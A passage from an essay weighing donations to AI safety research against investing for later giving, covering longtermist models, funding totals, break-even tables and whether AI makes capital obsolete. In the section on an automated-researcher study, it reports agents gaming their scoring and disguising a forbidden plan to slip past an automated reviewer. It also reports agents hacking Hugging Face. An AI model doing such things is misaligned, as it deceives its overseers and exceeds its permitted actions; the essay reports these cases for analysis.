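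The donor doesn't have to be sure that the risk will fall. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that it falls as in the third row, and otherwise expects it to stay constant, pays about $100 per life on the original estimate. If that estimate is 100 times too high, they need to put the chance at about one in four for AI spending to match nets.

### Effects that fade

Later events can end the difference a donation makes. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes two ways this can happen. A catastrophe might later destroy the civilisation that the donor helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have replaced it, either by evolving on Earth or by arriving from elsewhere.

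Let p be the amount by which a gift raises the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years, v the value of civilisation per year, and r the yearly rate of such cancelling events. If people stay on Earth and r isn't extremely small, the value of the gift after that date is roughly

p × v / r

A tenfold fall in r makes the gift ten times as valuable. If people spread through space at a steady speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and the gift's value becomes roughly proportional to 1/r^4. A tenfold fall in r can then make the gift 10,000 times as valuable.

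Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on people alive today. He deliberately chooses a low value for p, the amount by which the money raises humanity's chance of survival. The money pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years. He assumes that all that work together could raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point, which makes p 2 × 10^-14. The result then depends on r, the yearly probability of an event that would cancel the long-run effect of the spending. In the model with space settlement, reducing risk does more good if r is below one or two in ten thousand, depending on how much good the alternative does. If people never leave the Earth, r has to be below a few in a hundred million.

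The second threshold, which looks almost impossible to meet, is much easier to meet if p is higher. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI implies a p of 10^-8, half a million times the earlier figure. With that p, reducing risk is the better option, counting Earth alone, if r is below about 0.14% a year, even if the effect fades at the same rate during the first thousand years and the donor ignores all benefits in that time. That rate is roughly 13% a century, somewhat below the 20% in Thorstad's example. So whether the effects last long enough depends largely on how much the money achieves initially.

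Tarsney doubts that anyone can confidently predict a low r. Nobody 200 years ago could have imagined engineered viruses or dangerous AI, and people today may be equally unable to imagine later threats. But he thinks ruling out a low rate would also be overconfident. As with the hazard rate of a fund, the lowest plausible rate dominates the expected value. In his calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of space settlement and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is at most one in a million are together enough to make reducing risk the better choice. The argument still holds, but a donor who follows it is acting on very small probabilities.

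### Tiny probabilities

Suppose a donor can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill regard this kind of case as one of the most plausible threats to their argument.

Ignoring small probabilities causes problems too. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles, each very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a much larger prize. Someone with consistent preferences who prefers the certain prize at the start to the tiny chance at the end must at some point refuse to trade one gamble for the next. At that point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability.

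People also act on fairly small probabilities without seeming unreasonable. Cyclists wear helmets even though the risk of dying on a 35-mile ride is about one in a million. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion of AI spending prevents a catastrophe well above that, at one in 100,000 or more. But if the chance scales with spending, a $1,000 donation has about a one in a hundred billion chance of preventing one, and few everyday decisions depend on odds that small.

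The donor can reply that they are one of thousands giving to the same cause, like a voter whose own vote will probably not decide an election. This seems a good reply if the group as a whole has a reasonable chance of success, but not if its success matters only in an extremely unlikely future. Tarsney suggests that the case for reducing risk could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of around 10^-18. On more optimistic views, a donor could ignore outcomes with a total probability of up to about 10^-8 without changing the ranking. A donor who dislikes long odds therefore has more reason to fund risk reduction if they think that catastrophe is fairly likely and that money can help prevent it.

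### People who would never exist

The argument also assumes that it is good for more happy people to exist. Many philosophers deny this. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so they are not made worse off. On this view, the deaths of people alive now are still bad, but nearly all of the 10^14 lives must be left out of the calculation.

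A donor who values improving lives over creating new ones will find investing in capital relatively more attractive. Capital left to future generations improves the lives of people who will exist anyway, whereas preventing extinction mostly allows people to exist who otherwise would not.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI could make the future worse without causing extinction. A dictator might use advanced AI to suppress every rebellion and then hand power to a system that runs indefinitely. Billions of people might live under that system for as long as civilisation lasts, and preventing it would give future people better lives. The same reply works for someone who expects most future lives to be bad and so doesn't want to prevent extinction.

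The reply is less convincing if AI kills everyone and takes over their resources. The future might still contain many conscious beings, but they would be machines, and the donor would have to care about their welfare. Some person-affecting views also imply that futures containing different people can't be compared. Greaves and MacAskill think these views go too far, because any serious climate policy changes who is born. If such comparisons were impossible, governments would have no reason to protect the climate for the sake of people not yet born.

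### Counting only people alive now

Economists have reached similar recommendations without giving any weight to distant generations. They start from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. The American government spends about $7 million to save one more life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $70,000 to each person.

Jones applies this reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output to deal with COVID-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of national output each year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. The result depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, which is much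 harder to estimate than the value of a life.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. For example, a policy that lowered the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 330,000 Americans, which is worth $2.3 trillion if each life is valued at $7 million. They think democratic governments should rely on this argument rather than the one based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because that one could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for a minute reduction in risk.

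Saving a life for $12,500, as in the first row of the table above, would be a bargain for the American government, but a charitable donor can save one with malaria nets for about a third as much. So a donor who counts only present people could want governments to spend much more on AI risk and still give their own money to malaria charities.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in AI safety. But *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a reason people may not make them. People who expect humanity to die out care less about the future because they are less likely to live to see it. They can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children who will benefit from what they leave, but extinction would kill the children too. A greater risk of extinction can therefore weaken the incentive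 to invest in anything with later benefits, including preventing extinction.

This resembles Thorstad's result that the same reduction in risk is worth less when every century is dangerous. A constant extinction risk of 20% a century also reduces the expected value of money left for people 500 years from now by two-thirds, and a donor can't avoid that loss by choosing better investments.

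## What money spent on AI safety research buys

Unlike the search for dangerous asteroids, AI safety research has a rough deadline. Much of it will help only if developers have the results before they build a system too powerful to correct, and nobody knows when that will be.

The research may also affect whether humanity survives and how good its future is. In 2013 MIRI compared building a superintelligent machine to sending a space probe to colonise solar systems that will soon be out of reach because the universe is expanding. Once the probe has left, people on Earth can affect those systems only through what they put on board.

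Later researchers can also build on early results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of language models. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, 98% of the agents' methods built on an idea from 2023. Agents with a survey of earlier research closed 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while agents without it closed 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance.

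### From theory to experiments

In 2012 donors had very few options. *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a guide from that year, recommended two organisations, the Singularity Institute (which soon became MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Most researchers were still trying to work out which kinds of research would help. They disagreed about how to design a safe system, and even about whether advanced AI would be safer if it came sooner or later.

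A year later, MIRI's case for funding friendly AI research rested on three premises that Beckstead had helped formulate: the far future matters most, it depends on machine intelligence more than on anything else, and friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. MIRI considered the third premise the most doubtful, because better technological forecasting, or better science in general, might do more good. But it also worried that powerful people would ignore the problem until advanced AI was only a few decades away, leaving too little time to develop the necessary mathematics.

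Researchers in 2013 had no advanced systems to test, so they worked mostly on theory. Now they can experiment on commercial models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated agent that retrains language models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and vulnerability to some kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A donor can therefore check whether a method works on today's systems, though not whether it will work on much more capable ones.

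### How much money the field receives

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

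Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for thirteen philanthropic funders, which add up as follows:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Ten smaller funders | $97 million | $402 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

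These totals are probably somewhat too high. Some funders give to each other, so the table counts part of the money twice, and a few of the 2026 figures are targets. The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year across all its programmes, according to The Next Web (2026), but by November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants. The totals also include policy work, training and public communication, so research receives only part of the money.

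Governments spend much less. DSIT, the British science ministry, plans to give the country's AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has a budget of $11 million, which its parent agency, NIST, wants to raise to $28 million (NIST, 2026). A letter to congressional appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), puts the current budget at $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's work on AI.

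AI companies don't publish comparable totals for their own safety research. If they spent as much as all the philanthropists together, the field would still receive less than $4 billion a year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports those four firms' planned investment for the year. The total is about $390 for every dollar that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety, though some of it serves existing customers and does nothing to make AI more powerful.

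Much of the new philanthropic money goes to a few large organisations. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. Coefficient encourages groups like these to spend more on computing power and on salaries competitive with those at AI companies. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces a similar but smaller expansion at another research group.

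### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' study provides some evidence that money can buy measurable progress. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to test for, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small language model for about 30 minutes, checked the score and tried again.

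The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. If it made no progress on one test, it would score zero, so the agents couldn't ignore the hard ones. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

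For all ten behaviours, the top method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers on seven of the behaviours. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method for one behaviour. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

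An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training, so a donor's $1,000 would just about cover the agents' work on one behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that agents also outperformed human researchers on a less clearly defined problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

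The agents cheated in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but the researchers note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The results may not extend to more dangerous behaviour. Agents can only improve what somebody has found a way to measure, and some failures may appear only after a system has worked alone for days, which would make each experiment slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because capabilities researchers get feedback more easily.

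In the test closest to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its methods, so the score may overstate how safe the model became.

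### A break-even calculation

How much would $100 million have to lower the risk of catastrophe to do more good than a patient fund? At a real return of 5%, the fund would grow to $1.15 billion in 50 years. With a hazard rate of 0.5% a year for the fund, Trammell's tentative estimate, and 0.1% for humanity, the expected amount is about $850 million. If the trustees then buy malaria nets at today's price of $4,000 per life, they save about 212,000 people. AI safety research does more good if

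the fall in the probability of catastrophe × the number of lives at stake > 212,000

The table gives the smallest fall in probability that would be enough. In the last column, the cost of saving a life rises by 4% a year after inflation, so the fund saves only about 30,000 people.

| What the donor counts as lost in a catastrophe | Lives at stake | Break-even at today's cost per life | Break-even if the cost rises 4% a year |
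|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the people it kills | 8 billion | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Future lives too, with a risk of 20% in every century | 50 billion | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Future lives too, with 20% this century and 0.1% afterwards | 10 trillion | 1 in 47 million | 1 in 330 million |
| 10^14 future lives | 100 trillion | 1 in 470 million | 1 in 3.3 billion |

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the money, $100 million would reduce it by one in a million. That is not enough in the first row, enough in the second only if the cost of saving a life rises, and easily enough in the last two.

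Their estimate dates from when the field had much less money, and donors may already have funded the best projects. Coefficient's commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. If each doubling of spending halves the good that another dollar does, $100 million might now reduce the risk by only one in six million. Research would still do more good than the fund in the last two rows.

If the trustees will spend the money on reducing existential risk instead, the number of lives at stake no longer affects the comparison. The fund has about 8.5 times as much money in expectation, so if a dollar buys as much safety then as now, giving now is better only if there is more than about an 88% chance that the trustees will have nothing useful left to buy by the end of the 50 years. The case for giving now would be weaker if the fund could spend early when danger approached.

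### Whether AI systems would seek power

The probabilities in this calculation depend partly on why anyone expects AI to cause a catastrophe. A common argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it and may permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

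The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that many AI systems would seek power even if this meant permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines leading informal arguments and a leading mathematical theorem about power-seeking, and finds that none of them establishes this. Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, but he points out that many of these systems were very simple. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

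A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it will act when it works alone. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, though they could probably have explained why this was wrong. The incident doesn't establish the premise Thorstad doubts, since hacking a company is very far from disempowering humanity.

But a donor doesn't need to be sure of that premise. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate assumes only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe from AI this century. Someone who found Thorstad convincing might lower this to 0.01%. Spending $100 million would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in ten million, which is still enough in the last two rows of the table. Some safety research also helps stop people from misusing AI, a danger that doesn't depend on whether AI systems seek power.

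### Research that also speeds up AI

Safety research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which may bring the model's developer more customers and more money to build the next one. Warnings about danger can also encourage AI development. One reader of the 2012 guide worried that AI researchers who heard that advanced AI would be both dangerous and very powerful might believe only that it would be powerful.

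Safety research that brings advanced AI forward even slightly could cancel its own benefit. Suppose each extra year of preparation before advanced AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A project that lowers the risk by one in a million but brings advanced AI forward by an hour would then do slightly more harm than good.

Donors can reduce this danger by choosing research that adds little to what AI can do, such as tests for deception or ways of monitoring agents. But nobody can measure to within an hour how much a project hastens or delays advanced AI, and experts can misjudge much larger effects. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by a Coefficient grant-maker, said Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

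### Whether the field needs more money

Coefficient says its impact is limited mainly by staff time, not money. The post on grant-makers estimates that a new grant-maker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that this money would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. A donor who adds to such an account is in effect investing to give later.

A reader replied that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The grant-maker answered that some groups were waiting for Coefficient to assess them, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. Smaller funders have also found more good projects than they could pay for. Reviewers for the grantmaking.ai programme endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but its $1 million covered only 33.

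AI safety research seems to be short of people and, for smaller projects, of money. Money can attract more people, though slowly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity. If the results of Chen and colleagues hold up, donors can also replace some human work with computing, but only on problems where progress is easy to measure. Finding good founders and judging proposals will probably remain slow.

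### What companies would pay for anyway

A donation achieves less if a company would have paid for the same research. If there is an 80% chance that it would have, and the company spends what it saves on something unrelated to safety, the donation buys on average a fifth as much additional safety. Companies have reason to fix problems that annoy customers, such as sycophancy. Anthropic employees worked on Chen and colleagues' study and on the A3 agent, which suggests that companies will also pay to automate some of this research.

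AI companies have less reason to fund independent critics. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked Redwood to help investigate. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that groups like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. He adds that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that philanthropists can train people whom regulators may later hire.

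AI company employees may soon become major donors. Critics quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expect them to avoid organisations that want to slow AI down. A donor with no ties to the industry may therefore make more difference by funding good work that those employees would avoid.

### From published research to lower risk

No one has measured how much AI safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Counting publications is a poor substitute, because papers that no developer uses don't reduce the risk.

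The best available evidence of what safety research achieves is its effect on the systems that companies release. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common in its released models over time. It suspects that changes to its training, including its alignment training, are the cause. But its tests before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added more, including a hacking exercise that a model can't complete without breaking the rules.

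## Whether rapid technological change makes capital obsolete

These comparisons assume that a patient fund can keep earning about 5% a year for decades. One objection is that technology may soon change too fast for that. On this view, advanced AI would transform production, and today's machines, buildings and firms would lose most of their value, as canals did when railways arrived. Capital left to the far future would then be worth little, so the donor should spend the money now.

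The objection fails to distinguish three ways of losing money. A machine can become outdated, a firm can lose business to rivals that the investor doesn't own, and the price of a long-lived asset can fall because interest rates rise, even if the asset produces as much as before.

### Outdated machines

Suppose a fund buys a computer chip for $10,000 and rents it out for a year. Because better chips are coming, everyone expects this one to sell for only $7,000 at the end of the year. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, they will buy the chip only if it brings in at least $3,500 of rent, enough to cover the $3,000 fall in price and $500 of interest. With that rent, the fund ends the year with $10,500, a 5% return, even though the chip lost 30% of its value.

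The fund loses money only if the chip becomes outdated faster than buyers expected. If a surprisingly good new model cuts the old chip's price to $5,000, the fund ends up with $8,500, a loss of 15%. If the new model is late and the old chip sells for $9,000, the fund gains 25%. As long as buyers' forecasts are right on average, these surprises roughly cancel out over many purchases.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, divides a machine's rent into interest, physical wear and obsolescence. He suggests that AI hardware might lose 5% of its value to wear each year and another 20% to 30% to obsolescence. These figures are illustrative, but they are far above the 4.3% a year that Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, use for capital as a whole. Hardware that loses 30% a year has about 3% of its value left after ten years, while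 capital that loses 4.3% a year has 64%.

If a donor spends the rent from a chip and leaves the chip to the people of 2126, it will be worthless by the time they get it. A fund that spends $3,000 of the first year's rent on new chips still owns $10,000 of hardware and has another $500 to add to it. If the fund reinvests its rent this way every year for a century, it will have replaced its chips many times and will be about 131 times as large.

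Fast obsolescence limits how much hardware people build. In Albrecht's example, investors who want a 3% annual return for waiting will buy machines that lose 30% of their value a year only if each dollar of machinery produces at least 33 cents a year. But they still earn their 3% after depreciation on the machines they buy.

### How long AI chips last

Since 2025, investors have argued over whether technology companies write off their AI chips too slowly. The assumed lifetime of a chip greatly affects reported profits. A company that spreads the cost of a $10,000 chip evenly over six years records an expense of $1,667 a year, compared with $3,333 a year over three years. After three years on the six-year schedule, the company's books would still list the chip at $5,000, but if its market price falls by 30% a year, it would sell for $3,430.

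Shareholders lose money on this only if they believed the accounts, because investors who suspect that chips last three years will already pay less for the company's shares. But some evidence suggests that investors don't allow enough for obsolescence. In *Technological Obsolescence*, Ma used patents to measure how outdated companies' technology was. Shares in the companies with the most outdated technology returned 7% a year less than shares in those with the least, and Ma attributes the gap to overestimates of the outdated companies' profits. After ten years of such a gap, an investor in the first group would have about half as much money as an investor in the second. A fund that owns the whole market holds both groups, so it earns the average.

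Rapid progress in AI doesn't necessarily shorten a chip's useful life. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman (2018), in *Left Behind*, distinguish progress built into new machines from progress that makes people more productive with existing machines. New machines compete with old ones and lower their value. But a better algorithm that runs on existing chips could make those chips worth more. How long chips stay useful therefore depends partly on whether AI improves mainly through hardware or through software.

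### Firms that lose to newcomers

The best-documented case of firms losing value to a new technology is the American stock market of the 1970s. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that American shares were worth 113% of GDP in 1968 and 45% in 1974, and stayed near the lower level for a decade. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) attributes this fall to the computer. Large, old firms kept using the equipment and methods they knew, while the firms that would make the most of computers were still private or did not yet exist. Microsoft, for example, went public in 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, but companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

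New technology takes years to replace the old, but share prices can fall much sooner. In Hobijn and Jovanovic's model (*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, 2001), investors who see the change coming lower their valuation of old capital right away. Laitner and Stolyarov (*Technological Change and the Stock Market*, 2003) add that a new technology can make a firm's knowledge obsolete as well as its machines.

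Not everyone accepts that computers caused the crash. The price of oil also jumped in 1973, and some economists blame the crash on the slowdown in productivity that followed. Jovanovic replies that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, while shares in the industries that relied most on information technology fell furthest. Still, his explanation requires investors in 1973 to have foreseen the computer revolution, which is a lot to expect when Intel had only recently developed its second chip.

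New companies usually displace old ones slowly. Jovanovic reports that companies that went public before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the stock market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. The first rate halves their share in 31 years, and the second in 20. A donor who bought shares in a list of companies and never changed it would therefore own a steadily smaller part of the market.

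An index fund also buys new companies once they are on the market, but it has to pay for them. *Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) finds that total American dividends have grown about 2% a year faster than dividends per share of the S&P 500 index. The main reason is that new companies keep joining the index, and investors must sell some of their existing shares to buy them. An investor who spent all their dividends would see their fraction of total dividends fall by 86% over a century.

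A fund that reinvests its dividends can keep up with the market even as new companies displace old ones. If total dividends grow by 3% a year, dividends per share grow by 1%, and shares pay dividends of 4% of their price, the fund earns 5% a year. It grows faster than the market as a whole because it can use its dividends to buy shares in the new companies. Past stock returns already include losses from displacement, so a donor who bases a 5% forecast on them shouldn't subtract another 2% for the gap between growth in total dividends and growth in dividends per share.

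### If displacement speeds up

Past returns would be a poor guide if AI made displacement much faster. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2009) models an economy in which the share of output that goes to today's firms eventually falls towards zero. Part of the value of each new invention goes to future entrepreneurs, and nobody can buy shares today in the companies they will found.

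Kogan and colleagues estimate that public shareholders receive only about a quarter of the value of new investment opportunities, and that inventors and founders take the rest. If a wave of inventions creates $100 billion of new value and destroys $40 billion in old companies, the economy gains $60 billion, but public shareholders gain $25 billion and lose $40 billion. However, the estimate of the inventors' share is 77% with a standard error of 39 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out almost any split.

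*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, notes that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. New companies may therefore do much of their growing before an index fund can buy them, though a large charitable fund could invest in some earlier.

A fund can partly insure itself against displacement with growth stocks, shares in companies valued largely for what they may do in future. Gârleanu and colleagues expect these shares to perform better than others when innovation speeds up, and investors accept lower average returns in exchange. This insurance has been expensive. In the data that Kogan and colleagues use, the tenth of companies with the lowest market value relative to their assets returned about 6.5% a year more than the tenth with the highest.

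Investors can also pay too much for new technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi quote an account of earlier booms that ended with share prices falling 70% after inflation between 1901 and 1920, and 80% in the three years after the 1929 peak. The evidence on older companies is also hard to reconcile. Ma finds that companies with outdated technology do badly, but in the data on growth stocks, companies with low valuations do well. Trustees who can't tell which effect will dominate have good reason to own the whole market.

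### When interest rates rise

Even an asset that never becomes outdated can lose most of its price. Consider one that pays $1 a year forever, after inflation. Its price is

yearly income / r

where r is the real interest rate. At 2% it costs $50, and at 10% it costs $10. If interest rates jumped from 2% to 10% overnight, its owner would lose 80% on paper.

The asset still pays $1 a year, though. An owner who lives on the income notices no difference. An owner who reinvests it gains from the lower price, because each dollar now buys a tenth of another such asset instead of a fiftieth. The fund catches up with its old path when

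10 × 1.10^t = 50 × 1.02^t

which takes about 21 years. After 50 years it has $1,174 instead of $135, and after a century it has about $138,000 instead of $362.

But more money doesn't always do more good. Under the Ramsey rule with η = 1, an increase in growth of eight percentage points would raise interest rates by the same amount. If recipients' incomes grew just as fast, the good each dollar does would fall at the same pace as the extra interest accumulated. The good the fund could do would stay 80% below its old path for as long as the boom lasted.

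The fund does no more good if interest rates rise because people see an 8% chance of extinction each year. Its extra growth only makes up for the growing chance that no one will be left to receive the money. The fund would do more good than before only if it helped people whom the boom leaves behind, or paid for something whose value doesn't fall as people get richer, as might be true of preventing extinction.

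A fixed income is also an unusually bad case, because dividends on shares can grow with the economy. If dividends grow at a rate g, the price of a share is

yearly dividend / (r − g)

Suppose investors discount by 2% a year for impatience and growth rises from 2% to 6%. With η = 1, the interest rate rises from 4% to 8%, and shares still cost 50 times their yearly dividend. With η = 2, the rate rises from 6% to 14%, and the price falls from 25 times the dividend to 12.5 times. An index fund's dividends can therefore rise while its price falls, a possibility Trammell allows for after full automation. But the formula assumes that existing firms' dividends grow as fast as the economy, which is less likely if new firms capture much of the growth.

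### What bond markets seem to expect

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should show whether investors expect advanced AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and people who expect to die have almost none. Either expectation should push up long-term real rates. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low and concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. If investors are underestimating it, a fund that holds long-term bonds risks the sort of loss in the example above.

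The link between AI and interest rates may be weaker than this. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, which makes its effect on rates less clear. People who fear extinction also may not borrow and spend. Their savings will matter only if they survive, so they may plan for that case.

Bond prices around the release of new AI models offer a more direct test. *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds maturing in 10 to 30 years fell around releases in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Long-term interest rates should have risen if each release had made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation at the time, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative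 AI?* (2025), was that investors had lowered their forecasts of growth, their estimates of the chance of extreme outcomes, or both.

Andrews and Farboodi's later results make it harder to argue that the models had simply disappointed investors. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) covers 30 releases by four companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for weeks, but this happened mainly around releases that crowdsourced forecasters treated as good news about the pace of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi now think investors may be taking the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

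*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats it as a puzzle that good news about AI lowers interest rates. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the fall means that investors expect less growth. PIMCO, an investment firm, suggests that AI may lower rates by leading people to save more as a precaution and by improving the outlook for government finances.

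Displacement could also explain low interest rates. In the model of Gârleanu and colleagues, rates are lower than one would expect from total growth because people alive now expect newcomers to get much of the gain. Investors who think AI will make other people rich have a reason to save more.

These changes in yields are small. A fall from 2% to 1.9% raises the price of a bond that pays $1 a year forever from $50 to $52.63. News of AI progress has so far made long-term bonds slightly more valuable, but we can infer little from this about what interest rates would be once advanced AI did most of the work.

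### Which investments the objection defeats

The objection applies to leaving a particular machine or building to the far future. A data centre built today and locked until 2126 would probably be worth little more than its land. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is worse placed than almost any other asset to benefit from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. Its land might gain value if robot factories and solar panels need the space. But the median American house costs as much as more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so land itself usually accounts for little of a house's price. A sea wall may do better because, if somebody repairs it, it still holds back water after engineers have designed better ones.

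The objection is also fairly strong against saving to make the whole world richer, because the added capital lasts only if later owners keep replacing it, and AI chips need replacing every few years.

The argument that technological change makes capital obsolete is much weaker against a diversified fund that reinvests its income. In the opening example, a dollar left for a century grew to an expected $44 after allowing for the risks to the fund and to humanity. An unexpected loss of 80% at some point would reduce this to about $9, and a loss of about 98% would reduce it to the original dollar, assuming the fund still owned its shares and returned to its old growth rate afterwards.

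Repeated losses would do more damage. A fund that earned 5% a year but lost 80% of its value every 20 years would shrink by almost half in each 20-year period. But investors who had lived through two or three such losses would expect another, so they would pay less for shares and earn higher returns between losses.

A fund that plans to spend its money just before advanced AI arrives has less protection. If interest rates rise as investors come to expect advanced AI, long-term bonds will fall in price just when the trustees need to sell them, and they won't have 21 years to wait for the money to grow back. The trustees could avoid most of this loss by holding short-term bonds, whose prices change little when interest rates rise.

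## Whether owners of capital keep its value after advanced AI

Advanced AI might make owning capital matter more than ever. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that, without heavy redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines take over most work, or to their heirs. A charitable fund that kept its shares might do very well then.

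### Hammers and hands

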